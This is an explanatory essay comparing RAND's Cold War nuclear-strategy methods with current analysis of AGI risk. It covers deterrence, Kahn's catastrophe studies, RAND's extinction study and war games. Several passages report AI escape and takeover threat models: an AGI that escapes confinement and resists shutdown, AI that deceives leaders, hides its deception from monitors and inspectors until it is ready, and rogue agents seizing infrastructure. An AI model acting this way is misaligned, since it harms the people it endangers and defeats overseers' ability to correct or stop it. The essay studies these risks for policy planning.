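# Cold War nuclear strategy as a model for thinking about AGI risk

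## What is nuclear-strategy analysis, and how did it reach AGI?

Nuclear-strategy analysis is a set of methods that civilian researchers in the United States developed after 1945 to study a kind of war that nobody had fought and that might destroy both sides. It includes theories of deterrence, models of how a crisis turns into a war, comparisons of weapon systems by cost and effectiveness, war games, and detailed studies of what a nuclear attack would do. Much of it came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California. Since 2023 a group at RAND has applied the same methods to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically and militarily important thinking tasks. Security analysts elsewhere have since done the same.

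### RAND and the problem after 1945

The US Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. According to RAND's *Our History*, the aim was to retain the civilians whose work had helped win the Second World War. RAND left Douglas in 1948 and became an independent nonprofit. Its staff had unusual freedom. According to the anniversary essays in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), they had ready access to Air Force decision-makers, largely chose their own subjects, and did not have to defend Air Force doctrine.

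The atomic bomb gave strategists a problem with almost no history. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst formerly at RAND, quotes the political scientist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the American military had until then existed chiefly to win wars: "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." This change of purpose explains a good deal about why civilians came to matter. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so a general who had bombed factories in Germany had much less of an advantage over an economist on this subject than on conventional bombing.

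The civilians were not well prepared either. James Digby, who spent 40 years at RAND, recalled in the anniversary essays that most of the early staff "knew little about formal air strategy". One colleague had the library order the works of Sun Tzu, and another organised games of Kriegspiel, the blind chess of the old German General Staff. But they did have technical depth. Digby attributed RAND's influence to the many detailed studies behind its recommendations, including studies of radio propagation, structural design and the hardening of bases.

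Four of these people recur in the AGI debate. Brodie worked at RAND from 1951 to 1966 and wrote *Strategy in the Missile Age*. Admirers have called him "the original nuclear strategist", according to INFORMS's *Bernard Brodie at RAND*. Albert Wohlstetter led the studies of how American bombers could survive a surprise attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked in government and at Harvard, studied how two sides' expectations about each other can cause a war that neither wants. Herman Kahn, a physicist, led a study of civil defence and then analysed the course and aftermath of a nuclear war in *On Thermonuclear War*.

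Their ideas reached policy partly through hiring. Just before he became Secretary of Defense in 1961, Robert McNamara closely read a book on defence economics by RAND's Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, and he brought Hitch and several other RAND analysts into the Pentagon. Time magazine described the new civilians as "more learned in computers than in Clausewitz". One of them, Alain Enthoven, told an audience at the Naval War College that some people would resent the use of cold analysis on something as rich in tradition as war, but that there was "no sensible alternative in the nuclear age". Many people did resent it, and Time's *Defense*, a profile of Enthoven, describes generals losing their tempers when he analysed their policies.

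### Deterrence, first strikes and second strikes

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect either failure (deterrence by denial) or unacceptable harm (deterrence by punishment). A concrete silo that a Soviet warhead probably cannot crack deters by denial, while the missile inside it, aimed at Moscow, deters by punishment. Unlike denial, punishment requires the defender to know who attacked, which is easy after a missile attack but can be hard after sabotage or a cyberattack. Karl Mueller raises this difficulty about attacks on AGI projects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

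In the late 1950s most commentators assumed that once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, neither would dare to launch a first strike, the attack that opens a nuclear war. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disagreed. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had 10,000 warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, attacking would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs needed for a second strike, the retaliation, would probably never arrive. He put the odds of any one of the bombers surviving at about one in a million, even if they were kept at ten separate points in shelters strong enough to stand at the edge of a bomb crater.

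So deterrence depends less on how many weapons a country owns before a war than on the force that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for such a force: it must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker needs to stop it at only one of them. Strategists call a force that can clear all six a secure second strike. It guards against a disarming first strike, which aims to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Strategists call a first strike "splendid" if it would succeed completely.

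When both rivals have a secure second strike, each can destroy the other even after being attacked first. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD, and leaders can be in it without having chosen it.

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Suppose two rivals keep all their bombers on open runways, where one raid would destroy nearly all of them. Both prefer peace, which brings no loss, while war brings a loss of 10 to the side that strikes first and 100 to the side caught on the ground. If one government thinks there is a probability *p* that the other is about to attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100*p*, while attacking has a loss of 10. Attacking is therefore the better choice once *p* passes 0.1. The other government can make the same calculation and knows that its rival is making it, which is a reason to raise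 its own estimate of *p*. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, called this compounding of fears a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could trap two rational players who both understood their predicament.

If the bombers are instead kept in strong shelters, most of them survive a raid and retaliate. Striking first might then mean a loss of 90, and *p* would have to pass 0.9 before it made sense, even though neither side has become friendlier or given up any bombs. The figures are only illustrative, but RAND analysts had this worry in 1954, when they wrote that a vulnerable American bomber force was "an urgent invitation".

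The attack in this example is preemptive, since each side strikes because it believes the other is about to. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a government may consider one even when no threat is imminent. Preventive attacks come up more often in the AGI debate.

### From nuclear weapons to AGI

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, who led the work, described its question in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* as how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They accepted that timelines and consequences were uncertain, but argued that assuming AGI would not come exposed the country to being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". Project RAND's founders would have recognised this case for thinking ahead of the evidence, since waiting for it may leave too little time.

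AGI has no agreed definition, but most of the definitions in the essays by Kreps and colleagues combine human-level or better performance on valuable tasks, a wide range of abilities, and some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all thinking tasks. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Misalignment need not lead to loss of control, because developers may notice the fault and switch the system off, but the danger is more serious if the system's goals give it a reason to resist.

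Mitre and Predd set out the security consequences of AGI in a February 2025 RAND paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. A month later, Mitre presented them to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee in testimony with the same title (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans, and to consider what the government would do.

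The first of the five problems is the "wonder weapon", a decisive capability that appears suddenly and gives its owner a large first-mover advantage. Mitre's example is a system that finds holes in an enemy's cyberdefences so well that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. The word "splendid" comes from nuclear planning, but the example is narrower than the phrase suggests because a country that had lost its cyberweapons would still have its nuclear ones.

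Systemic shifts in power would come more slowly. AGI could change the balance between hiding forces and finding them, between precision and numbers, or between centralised and decentralised command. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. This is in slight tension with the idea of a wonder weapon, because if adoption matters more, there is less to gain from reaching AGI first or from attacking a rival to stop it from doing so.

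The problem of empowered nonexperts is that AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" for weapons of mass destruction or dangerous malware, explaining each step to someone who could not have worked it out alone. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build such a weapon is a long way from building one, but adds that AI agents able to carry out tasks themselves may narrow that gap.

With artificial entities, the AI itself becomes an actor in world affairs. Mitre describes an AGI that escapes confinement, operates across cyberspace beyond human control, and in the extreme case resists being turned off.

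The last problem, instability, arises from the pursuit of AGI, whether or not anyone achieves it. Governments would act on what they believed about a rival's progress and intentions, and those beliefs could be wrong. A race for superiority might then start the war that superiority was meant to deter. Of the five problems, this one most resembles the Cold War problem of the bombers on the runway.

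*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published the same month, draws more openly on nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They cite Herman Kahn and write that a strategy for superintelligence requires "thinking about the unthinkable", as his analysis of nuclear war did. They sort the threats into rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. For the rivalry between states, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime modelled on MAD in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

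RAND now does this work at its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which Predd directs. The centre's staff have run hundreds of "Day After" games, in which players simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's principals and recommend a response to an AI crisis.

The Air Force paid for the early nuclear studies. RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts fund the AGI work. In September 2025, those gifts came from, or on the recommendation of, one named individual, Jaan Tallinn, and seven organisations: Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, DALHAP Investments, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Ergo Impact and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 according to Longterm Wiki, made one gift of $6 million, which RAND's president allocated to the centre then housing the initiative. It filed the gift under potential risks from advanced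 AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over findings. Readers should still know that at least one major funder already considered the danger serious, just as readers in the 1950s should have known who was paying for studies of bombers. The 1950s precedent is somewhat reassuring, since Wohlstetter's team told the Air Force that its basing plans were wrong.

### Danger from rivals and danger from the AI itself

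Two of Mitre's problems, instability and artificial entities, point to dangers that are easy to confuse. The first is that states fight over AGI by racing for it, attacking each other's projects, or using it against each other. The second is that AI systems act against people, whichever state built them. Weapons in the hands of nonexperts are a separate danger, familiar to nonproliferation specialists.

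The word "stability" makes the confusion worse. The editors of the essays by Kreps and colleagues note that it generally refers to conflict between states. An AGI race could be stable in that sense, with no government tempted to attack another, and still end with humans losing control of AGI.

Each danger makes the other worse. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, argues that competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if a state loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority, it endangers every other state. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate but interdependent requirements. Humans need a way to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful agency, and rival powers need enough stability between them to make building such an arrangement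 possible.

The nuclear methods apply more clearly to rivalry between governments than to misaligned AI. Deterrence theory and models of crisis stability assume at least two parties who value something they could lose, can understand a threat, and change their behavior in response. Governments usually fit that description. Whether a misaligned AI would is an open question that the Cold War literature does not settle. Rehman observes that the alignment problem has no nuclear equivalent. Nuclear security is ultimately a matter of controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, whereas AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

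Systems analysis and war games also developed around the Soviet threat, but they depend on it less. An analyst can compare safeguards against a runaway AI by cost and effectiveness, or have officials rehearse their response to one. Both methods require believable assumptions about how the AI would behave. Kahn's practice of studying a catastrophe in detail transfers even more easily, because many of his questions about damage and recovery apply whatever the cause of the disaster.

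The strategists also worried about wars that no government had chosen. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that analysts had left accidental war to the novelists. Scholars of organisations later developed two rival accounts of such failures. According to normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and so tightly coupled that one fault spreads before anyone can stop it. According to high-reliability theory, well-designed organisations can run hazardous systems with very few accidents. Both theories concern harm that nobody intended, which makes them the closest match in the nuclear tradition for an AI that slips out of its developers' control. But they are about reactors, aircraft carriers and missile crews, where the equipment breaks or its operators make mistakes, and the equipment has no goals of its own.

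## Why study a catastrophe in detail?

Herman Kahn accepted that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but he argued that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others and that a government's preparations could affect which kind it suffered. In 2025, three RAND researchers did similarly grim, detailed work to examine whether AI could kill every human being. Kahn's method is harder to apply to extinction, because his argument was about how much of a country would survive.

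### Kahn's grades of disaster

*On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of Kahn's lectures at Princeton. It sold 30,000 copies, according to John Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings. (Albert Wohlstetter, who led the bomber studies, was someone else.) Many of its readers knew nuclear war from Nevil Shute's bestselling novel *On the Beach*, in which fallout kills everybody. Kahn applied the government's data on the effects of nuclear weapons to many ways a war might go. He found that "disasters come in very different sizes", in the words of a Hoover Institution summary.

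He illustrated this with a table headed "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", which sets numbers of dead against the years the economy would need to recover. These are some of its rows:

| Dead | Years to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so the last row describes the death of nearly nine in ten. Every row is horrible, but a policy that cuts deaths from 40 million to 10 million saves 30 million people and spares the country 15 years of poverty. An official who refuses to tell the rows apart has no reason to adopt it. Kahn wrote that people found it hard to distinguish 2 million deaths from 100 million in the early 1950s, but could do so by the end of the decade.

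Kahn divided a war into stages to work out which row it would lead to. The stages ran from peacetime preparations through the attack, the fallout, the first months of survival and repair, and the restarting of the economy to the medical and genetic damage to later generations. The country has to get through all of them, since a shelter that saves people from the blast does little good if they starve later. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) treated the late stages as something a leader might weigh when deciding whether to go to war.

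He pointed to the Soviet Union as evidence that a country could recover. In the Second World War it lost a third of its wealth, and the Germans occupied territory with 40 percent of its people and industry, yet it rebuilt in six years. The precedent is real, but it favors his argument because the Soviet Union lost its cities over years and had a large unoccupied territory to rebuild from. A nuclear attack could hit every industrial region in an afternoon.

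Kahn's optimism about nuclear war made him notorious. He wrote that, with adequate preparation, a nuclear war would still allow "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors and their descendants". The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, a review of Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's book about him, describes his proposals for underground factories and for caverns where New Yorkers could shelter during an attack. He imagined telling a president who feared losing almost every American city that "we've built some spares". Ghamari-Tabrizi and other critics found the plans far-fetched.

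The round numbers in the table show how rough the estimates were. Kahn defended using them, arguing that numbers are the only accurate way to communicate even an intuition, and said he had taken care to include words like "about" and "might". But these hedges could not account for a hazard he did not know about. His list of stages, though unusually thorough for its time, left out what may be the deadliest one, nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate and ruins harvests. Scientists worked out that theory only in the early 1980s.

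### Newman's objection and Kahn's reply

James R. Newman, who had helped draft the American law on atomic energy, reviewed Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* for *Scientific American* in March 1961. He called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and jokingly asked whether Kahn really existed. A later reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* reported, with mock surprise, that Kahn did exist.

A serious worry about studying nuclear war in detail is that the analysis makes war more likely. A leader who expects nuclear war to end the world will go to great lengths to avoid it, but after seeing a table of recovery times, the same leader may think of war as one option among several.

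"In Defense of Thinking", part of Kahn's *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), answered critics who objected to studying nuclear war in detail. Kahn compared them to ancient kings who punished messengers for bad news, which he said "did not change the news; it simply slowed up its delivery". To those who found his tone callous, he replied that nobody shows a surgeon photographs of the patient's children during an operation. Others thought rational analysis was useless when leaders are irrational. Kahn replied that an engineer can use rational methods to design a safety system for an asylum, and that nobody would give the job to an inmate.

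He also argued that despair is dangerous. People who assume that annihilation is inevitable do not prepare, and they feel pressure either to give in to the enemy or to start a preventive war. This is his best answer to Newman, because it shows that refusing to analyse war can also make war more likely.

It does not fully answer the objection, though. Kahn wanted American nuclear threats to deter more than a direct attack on the United States, and he wrote that such threats would reassure allies only if the allies believed they could survive a general war. His own strategy therefore relied on the link Newman feared between expecting to survive and being willing to take risks. But he also told governments to make large sacrifices in peacetime to prevent accidents, and never to look "trigger-happy". Whether his analysis made war more or less likely depended on which of these lessons a leader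 took from it.

Kahn conceded that people are often better off ignoring a grim prospect when studying it cannot make it any less grim. This matters for AI because it means that his method of studying a catastrophe in detail is justified only if it helps people find something they can do.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Sixty-four years after Newman's review, *Scientific American* ran an article by Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who, like Kahn, had studied a catastrophe in detail. Vermeer had proposed a study of whether AI could exterminate humanity, and he carried it out with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. RAND published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025.

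As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team doubted that forecasts were much use to policymakers. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, but an official can't tell from such a number what to guard. The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They counted only the death of the whole species, not the collapse of civilisation.

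RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tries to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would be enough to refute it, but a failed search by three researchers would not prove it. The report examines three threats that people commonly regard as existential.

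The team considered several ways AI might cause a nuclear launch. A government might deliberately bring AI into its nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive leaders with propaganda about an enemy or false technical signals, or take control through computer networks if safeguards weakened in the future. The team then supposed that an AI could somehow fire all of the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries own, and asked whether anyone would survive. They concluded that some people would, and that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" by this route. People are too numerous and too spread out to target directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the areas with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

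A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reducing 8 billion people to 5,000 would require killing about 99.99994 percent of them. That figure slightly overstates the survivors' prospects, because 5,000 people scattered over six continents are not one population. The team still judged that someone could probably design pathogens that are nearly always lethal, and that AI could help to spread them quickly. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. An AI would have to find and kill them after the staff of its own power stations and data centres had died. The team could not say whether extinction by this route was likely, but could not rule it out.

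**Geoengineering.** The team judged that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Of the three routes, this one has the most certain physics but the vaguest role for AI. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale while hiding its purpose and effects from international monitors, and the team admitted that it was unclear how it would do this.

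Testing the routes separately may make each look harder than it is. The report acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine them. For instance, if it used nuclear weapons on the places where people had survived a pandemic, the disease would not need to be as lethal. A smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as an objective and control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and overlooking what it was doing. Finally, it would have to keep running without human maintainers, because a collapsing society would still have survivors. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. They also thought it plausible that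 someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and Vermeer notes that developers have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception in AI.

So according to the report, AI might still cause extinction, but none of these scenarios could happen by accident and each would be immensely difficult to carry out. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research, all of which would be worth doing for other reasons. He rejects shutting AI development down, arguing that a shutdown makes sense only if people do not care much about the benefits. That argument is too hasty, because someone could value the benefits highly and still think that extinction would be a greater loss, or that a delay would lose only a small part of those benefits.

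### When there is no recovery

Kahn wrote that arms control could lower the risks of war by making dangerous events rarer, making such events less likely to lead to war, or reducing the damage if war came. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous crisis has a probability of 0.2, that a crisis turns into war with a probability of 0.1, and that war would kill 100 million people. Expected deaths are then 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 million, or 2 million. Halving any of the three figures lowers the total to 1 million, so a shelter programme that halves the deaths in a war reduces expected deaths as much as diplomacy that halves the probability of a crisis.

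If nobody survives a catastrophe, no recovery plan can reduce the loss, so every useful measure has to work beforehand. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an expert who answered a survey on resilience complained that the questions seemed to assume humans would still exist. A shelter might have some value if it let a few people survive, but only against a hazard that passes, like fallout.

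Unlike a war or a plague, an AI that attacked humanity might not go away. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had permanently escaped human control would have no need to hurry and could use old-fashioned means, such as ordering one part of the population to kill another. This makes RAND's finding that a few thousand survivors could revive the species less reassuring. They could do so after a war or a plague, but their prospects would be much worse if whatever attacked them were still in charge. RAND did consider follow-up attacks, but its scenarios mostly concern an AI that has to win while people still run the world. The Observatory is concerned with what happens after people have lost control.

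Kahn's table measures disaster by deaths and years of recovery, so it also fits permanent loss of control poorly. People might live for centuries without regaining control, which would give the table a row with few or no deaths and no recovery date. The survey respondent thought humans might lose power gradually, as well as through a sudden takeover. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature, separates global catastrophe, irrecoverable collapse and extinction, which is a better scale for AI than a death count.

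Kahn did consider an unsurvivable outcome. He imagined a Doomsday Machine that would automatically destroy the world if an enemy committed any of a list of provocations. It had several of the qualities he wanted in a deterrent, since it would be frightening, inexorable and persuasive, and perhaps also cheap and safe from accidents. He rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill too many people. Instead of recommending that people study how to recover from such a device, he thought nobody should build it, which is close to what the most pessimistic critics of AI say about superintelligence.

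### A threat that chooses its route

Fallout falls on sound and cracked shelters alike, but a Soviet planner would have looked for weaknesses, and Kahn warned against assuming that the enemy would make the attack Americans preferred. Still, the planner was human and worked with weapons that American scientists broadly understood. An analyst who lists the routes open to a superintelligence is studying an adversary that isn't human and whose methods scientists don't broadly understand.

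Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the strongest statement of this problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program much better than any human. The player can confidently predict that Stockfish will win, but not which moves it will win with, because anyone who could predict those would play as well as Stockfish. A superintelligence could also use technology that people do not yet know is possible, much as the Spanish arrived with guns that the Aztecs knew nothing about. Yudkowsky and Soares include one detailed story of extinction, but they warn that the real events would be different.

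If this is right, blocking the three routes that RAND examined would make little difference, because the AI would take a fourth. The two also disagree with RAND about motive. They expect a superintelligence to use the Earth's matter and energy for its own goals, killing people as a side effect, much as building work kills ants, rather than out of hatred or a aim of extinction. RAND's claim that extinction requires intent holds for the scenarios its team studied, where an AI must work in secret against people who could still stop it, but it is much less convincing for an AI that people can no longer stop.

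The chess comparison, however, assumes that both sides start with equal resources. A grandmaster who starts a queen ahead will usually beat the best program, and in a conflict with AI, humans would start with control of the factories, power stations and armies. A superintelligence would probably still have to run experiments and build things, and thinking alone may not shorten that work. There may also be limits on what it could compute. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a large enough advantage in intelligence makes up for starting with fewer resources, and that people would probably hand over control of theirs, since companies want AI to run factories.

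The usefulness of a list of routes to catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how far ahead of people the AI is. The list is of little use against a system that vastly outthinks everyone who made the list, but it may be very useful against one roughly as capable as a good human team. AI developers will presumably build many such systems before they build anything stronger.

### What studying the routes can still do

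Some AI disasters would leave most people alive, and for these Kahn's reasoning works as he intended. A system might disrupt hospitals and electricity for a week or a year before its operators regained control. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), treats loss of control as an emergency to plan for. Under its definition, loss of control occurs whenever human oversight fails to constrain the AI adequately, so people may regain control, and a good response can reduce the harm.

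Treating every AI failure as the end of the world could lead governments to neglect the failures people could survive. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* warns that careless comparisons between AI and a nuclear attack encourage the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. Kahn made the same complaint about people who saw nothing between peace and annihilation. The warning applies less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue for expecting the worst from superintelligence in particular, but it does apply to anyone who extends their conclusion to weaker systems.

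Studying the routes also meets Kahn's condition that thinking should improve something. Developers and governments can use RAND's four requirements as warning signs. An AI that deceives its testers is closer to meeting one of them, and a robot workforce that could keep data centres running without people would meet another. Inspectors looking for factories that make enormous quantities of a heat-trapping gas would be able to see them. The barriers would also help against human enemies, since pandemic surveillance works the same way whether a person or an AI released the disease.

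The signs are more useful for detecting danger than for ruling it out. An AI that understood the list would have a reason to hide its deception and wait until the robots were ready, so a year without signs might mean either that the barriers were working or that nothing had yet tested them. AI's dependence on human workers is the barrier that gives the most protection now, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to remove it.

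Even a good warning helps only if someone knows how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about uncontrolled AI agents. The participants asked for much the same things Kahn had wanted in place before a nuclear war, including infrastructure that could withstand an attack and a detailed plan for responding to one.

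## Can analysis and war games guide choices nobody has faced?

RAND developed systems analysis for decisions that officials could not base on past experience. The analyst compares whole policies or weapon systems by cost and effectiveness, then checks whether the best one stays best when the assumptions change. This worked well when the Air Force had to decide where to keep its bombers, because RAND could calculate what an atomic bomb would do to a parked aircraft. Nobody can calculate what an AGI would do, so RAND's researchers on AGI have leaned more on war games, which need fewer numbers but also prove less.

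### Where to keep the bombers

In the early 1950s the Air Force planned to keep most of its bombers in the United States and fly them to bases overseas when a war began. Most were B-47s, which could attack targets up to about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Soviet industry was 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from their American bases. According to RAND, the Air Staff asked it to study the problem in 1951, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, had the work sped up in 1952. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) gave the full results.

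A systems analysis starts with an objective, and a careless choice of objective can decide the result in advance. If the Air Force had wanted only to reach Soviet targets as cheaply as possible, it would have chosen the nearest bases. Wohlstetter's team asked which system could destroy a given set of industrial targets at the lowest cost while Soviet bombers were attacking it. Including the attack mattered a great deal, because bases close to the enemy are also easy for it to reach.

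The team then listed four alternatives. In two, the bombers would operate in wartime from overseas bases, either close to the Soviet Union or at an intermediate distance. In the other two, they would operate from the United States and refuel on the way, either from tanker aircraft or at overseas bases.

The team then modelled what each system would cost and achieve, using four distances: from a base to its targets, to good entry points through the Soviet defences, to its own supplies, and to the airfields from which the enemy could attack it. Moving a base changes all four, so the team had to work out their combined effect. A B-47 force that used tankers to operate at 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as one operating at 1,750, and at 5,200 it cost ten times as much, because each additional tanker added less range than the one before. A refuelling base on the ground added only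 about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. For a summer campaign to destroy 80 percent of the targets, air refuelling cost 3.2 times as much as ground refuelling.

Effectiveness depended on how many bombers survived. The team estimated that a surprise attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers while they were in the United States. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of them away, and losses would fall below 20 percent. Crews overseas would seldom have that much time. Five-sixths of the planned operating bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor, and a few bombs there could destroy most of the bombers that had survived the attack at home. But a bomber that landed near Soviet territory only to refuel would be on the ground for just two or three hours, at a time the Soviets would have to guess.

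The team also had to choose which cost to measure. Extra defences at the overseas bases raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 percent but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 percent. An official who looked only at the purchase price would have rejected the defences.

Wohlstetter's team admitted that they had "no reliable knowledge of what Russian capabilities will be in 1956", so they varied the assumptions. If the Soviets aimed 30 bombs at the bomber force, the bases close to Soviet territory did worse than ground refuelling but better than air refuelling. If the Soviets aimed 120, those bases became as expensive as air refuelling. Ground refuelling stayed well ahead in both cases. The team also assumed that the enemy would arrange its forces to exploit each system's weaknesses. Analysts call an option robust if it does well across many possible futures, even if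 it isn't the best in every one. The Air Force was lucky that the robust option was also the cheapest.

Some of the team's smaller recommendations were robust in another way, because they tolerated false alarms. The team proposed that radar reports of unknown aircraft should automatically trigger an evacuation of the bombers, at a threshold low enough to send them away two or three times a year. This many false alarms would be acceptable because the team also wanted to separate the evacuation plan from the attack plan. A mistaken warning would then waste some fuel and disrupt a night's sleep, but it would not send bombers to attack.

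The study's effect is harder to judge. RAND's analysts presented the study throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. By April 1954, Wohlstetter's team could report that the Air Force had adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium-bomber wings and that its plans were moving closer to the system they preferred. They had started to call the old plan "formerly programmed". But they attributed changes in the plan to the growing Soviet stockpile, which the Air Force could see for itself. The study probably sped up a change that the Air Force had other reasons to make.

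### When people replace the equations

An analyst who models bomber bases decides in advance how the parts of the model affect one another, and will usually get the same answer from the same inputs. In a war game, people make the decisions, so two groups given the same facts may act quite differently. This makes games a poor way to calculate outcomes, but they can be useful earlier, when nobody knows which factors belong in the model. Smith and colleagues make this case for games about AGI. They also expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, because AGI's effects may be very large but nobody can say in advance what form they will take.

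Their games follow a RAND format called "The Day After". *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson's (2026) critical essay on such exercises, traces the name to a film about the aftermath of a nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched on television in 1983. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND used the format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on computer networks in the 1990s. In the network exercises, senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through a hypothetical crisis in a regional conflict.

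The AGI version takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on an event 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like today's. They discuss their objectives and options and recommend a course of action. In a second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, and the players look back at their first advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts identify the judgements the advice depended on, the capabilities the players lacked, and the plans they wished someone had written.

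Rich Girven, who helps to run the games, reported in October 2025 that the team had played nine scenarios a total of 52 times. Short games make this many sessions possible, and the organisers wanted a wide range of players. But two hours leaves little time to discover that a plan doesn't work.

### Rogue agents in Los Angeles

Robot Insurgency is the scenario closest to the danger from AI itself. Smith and colleagues ran it four times, starting in spring 2025. The players hear that a cyberattack has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate,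 and their motives are unknown.

The designers had withheld the attacker's identity, so every group argued about it. The game was more useful for showing that the best responses to the different suspects were incompatible. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war, calling for a forceful response to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government that guessed wrong might start a confrontation with the country whose cooperation it most needed.

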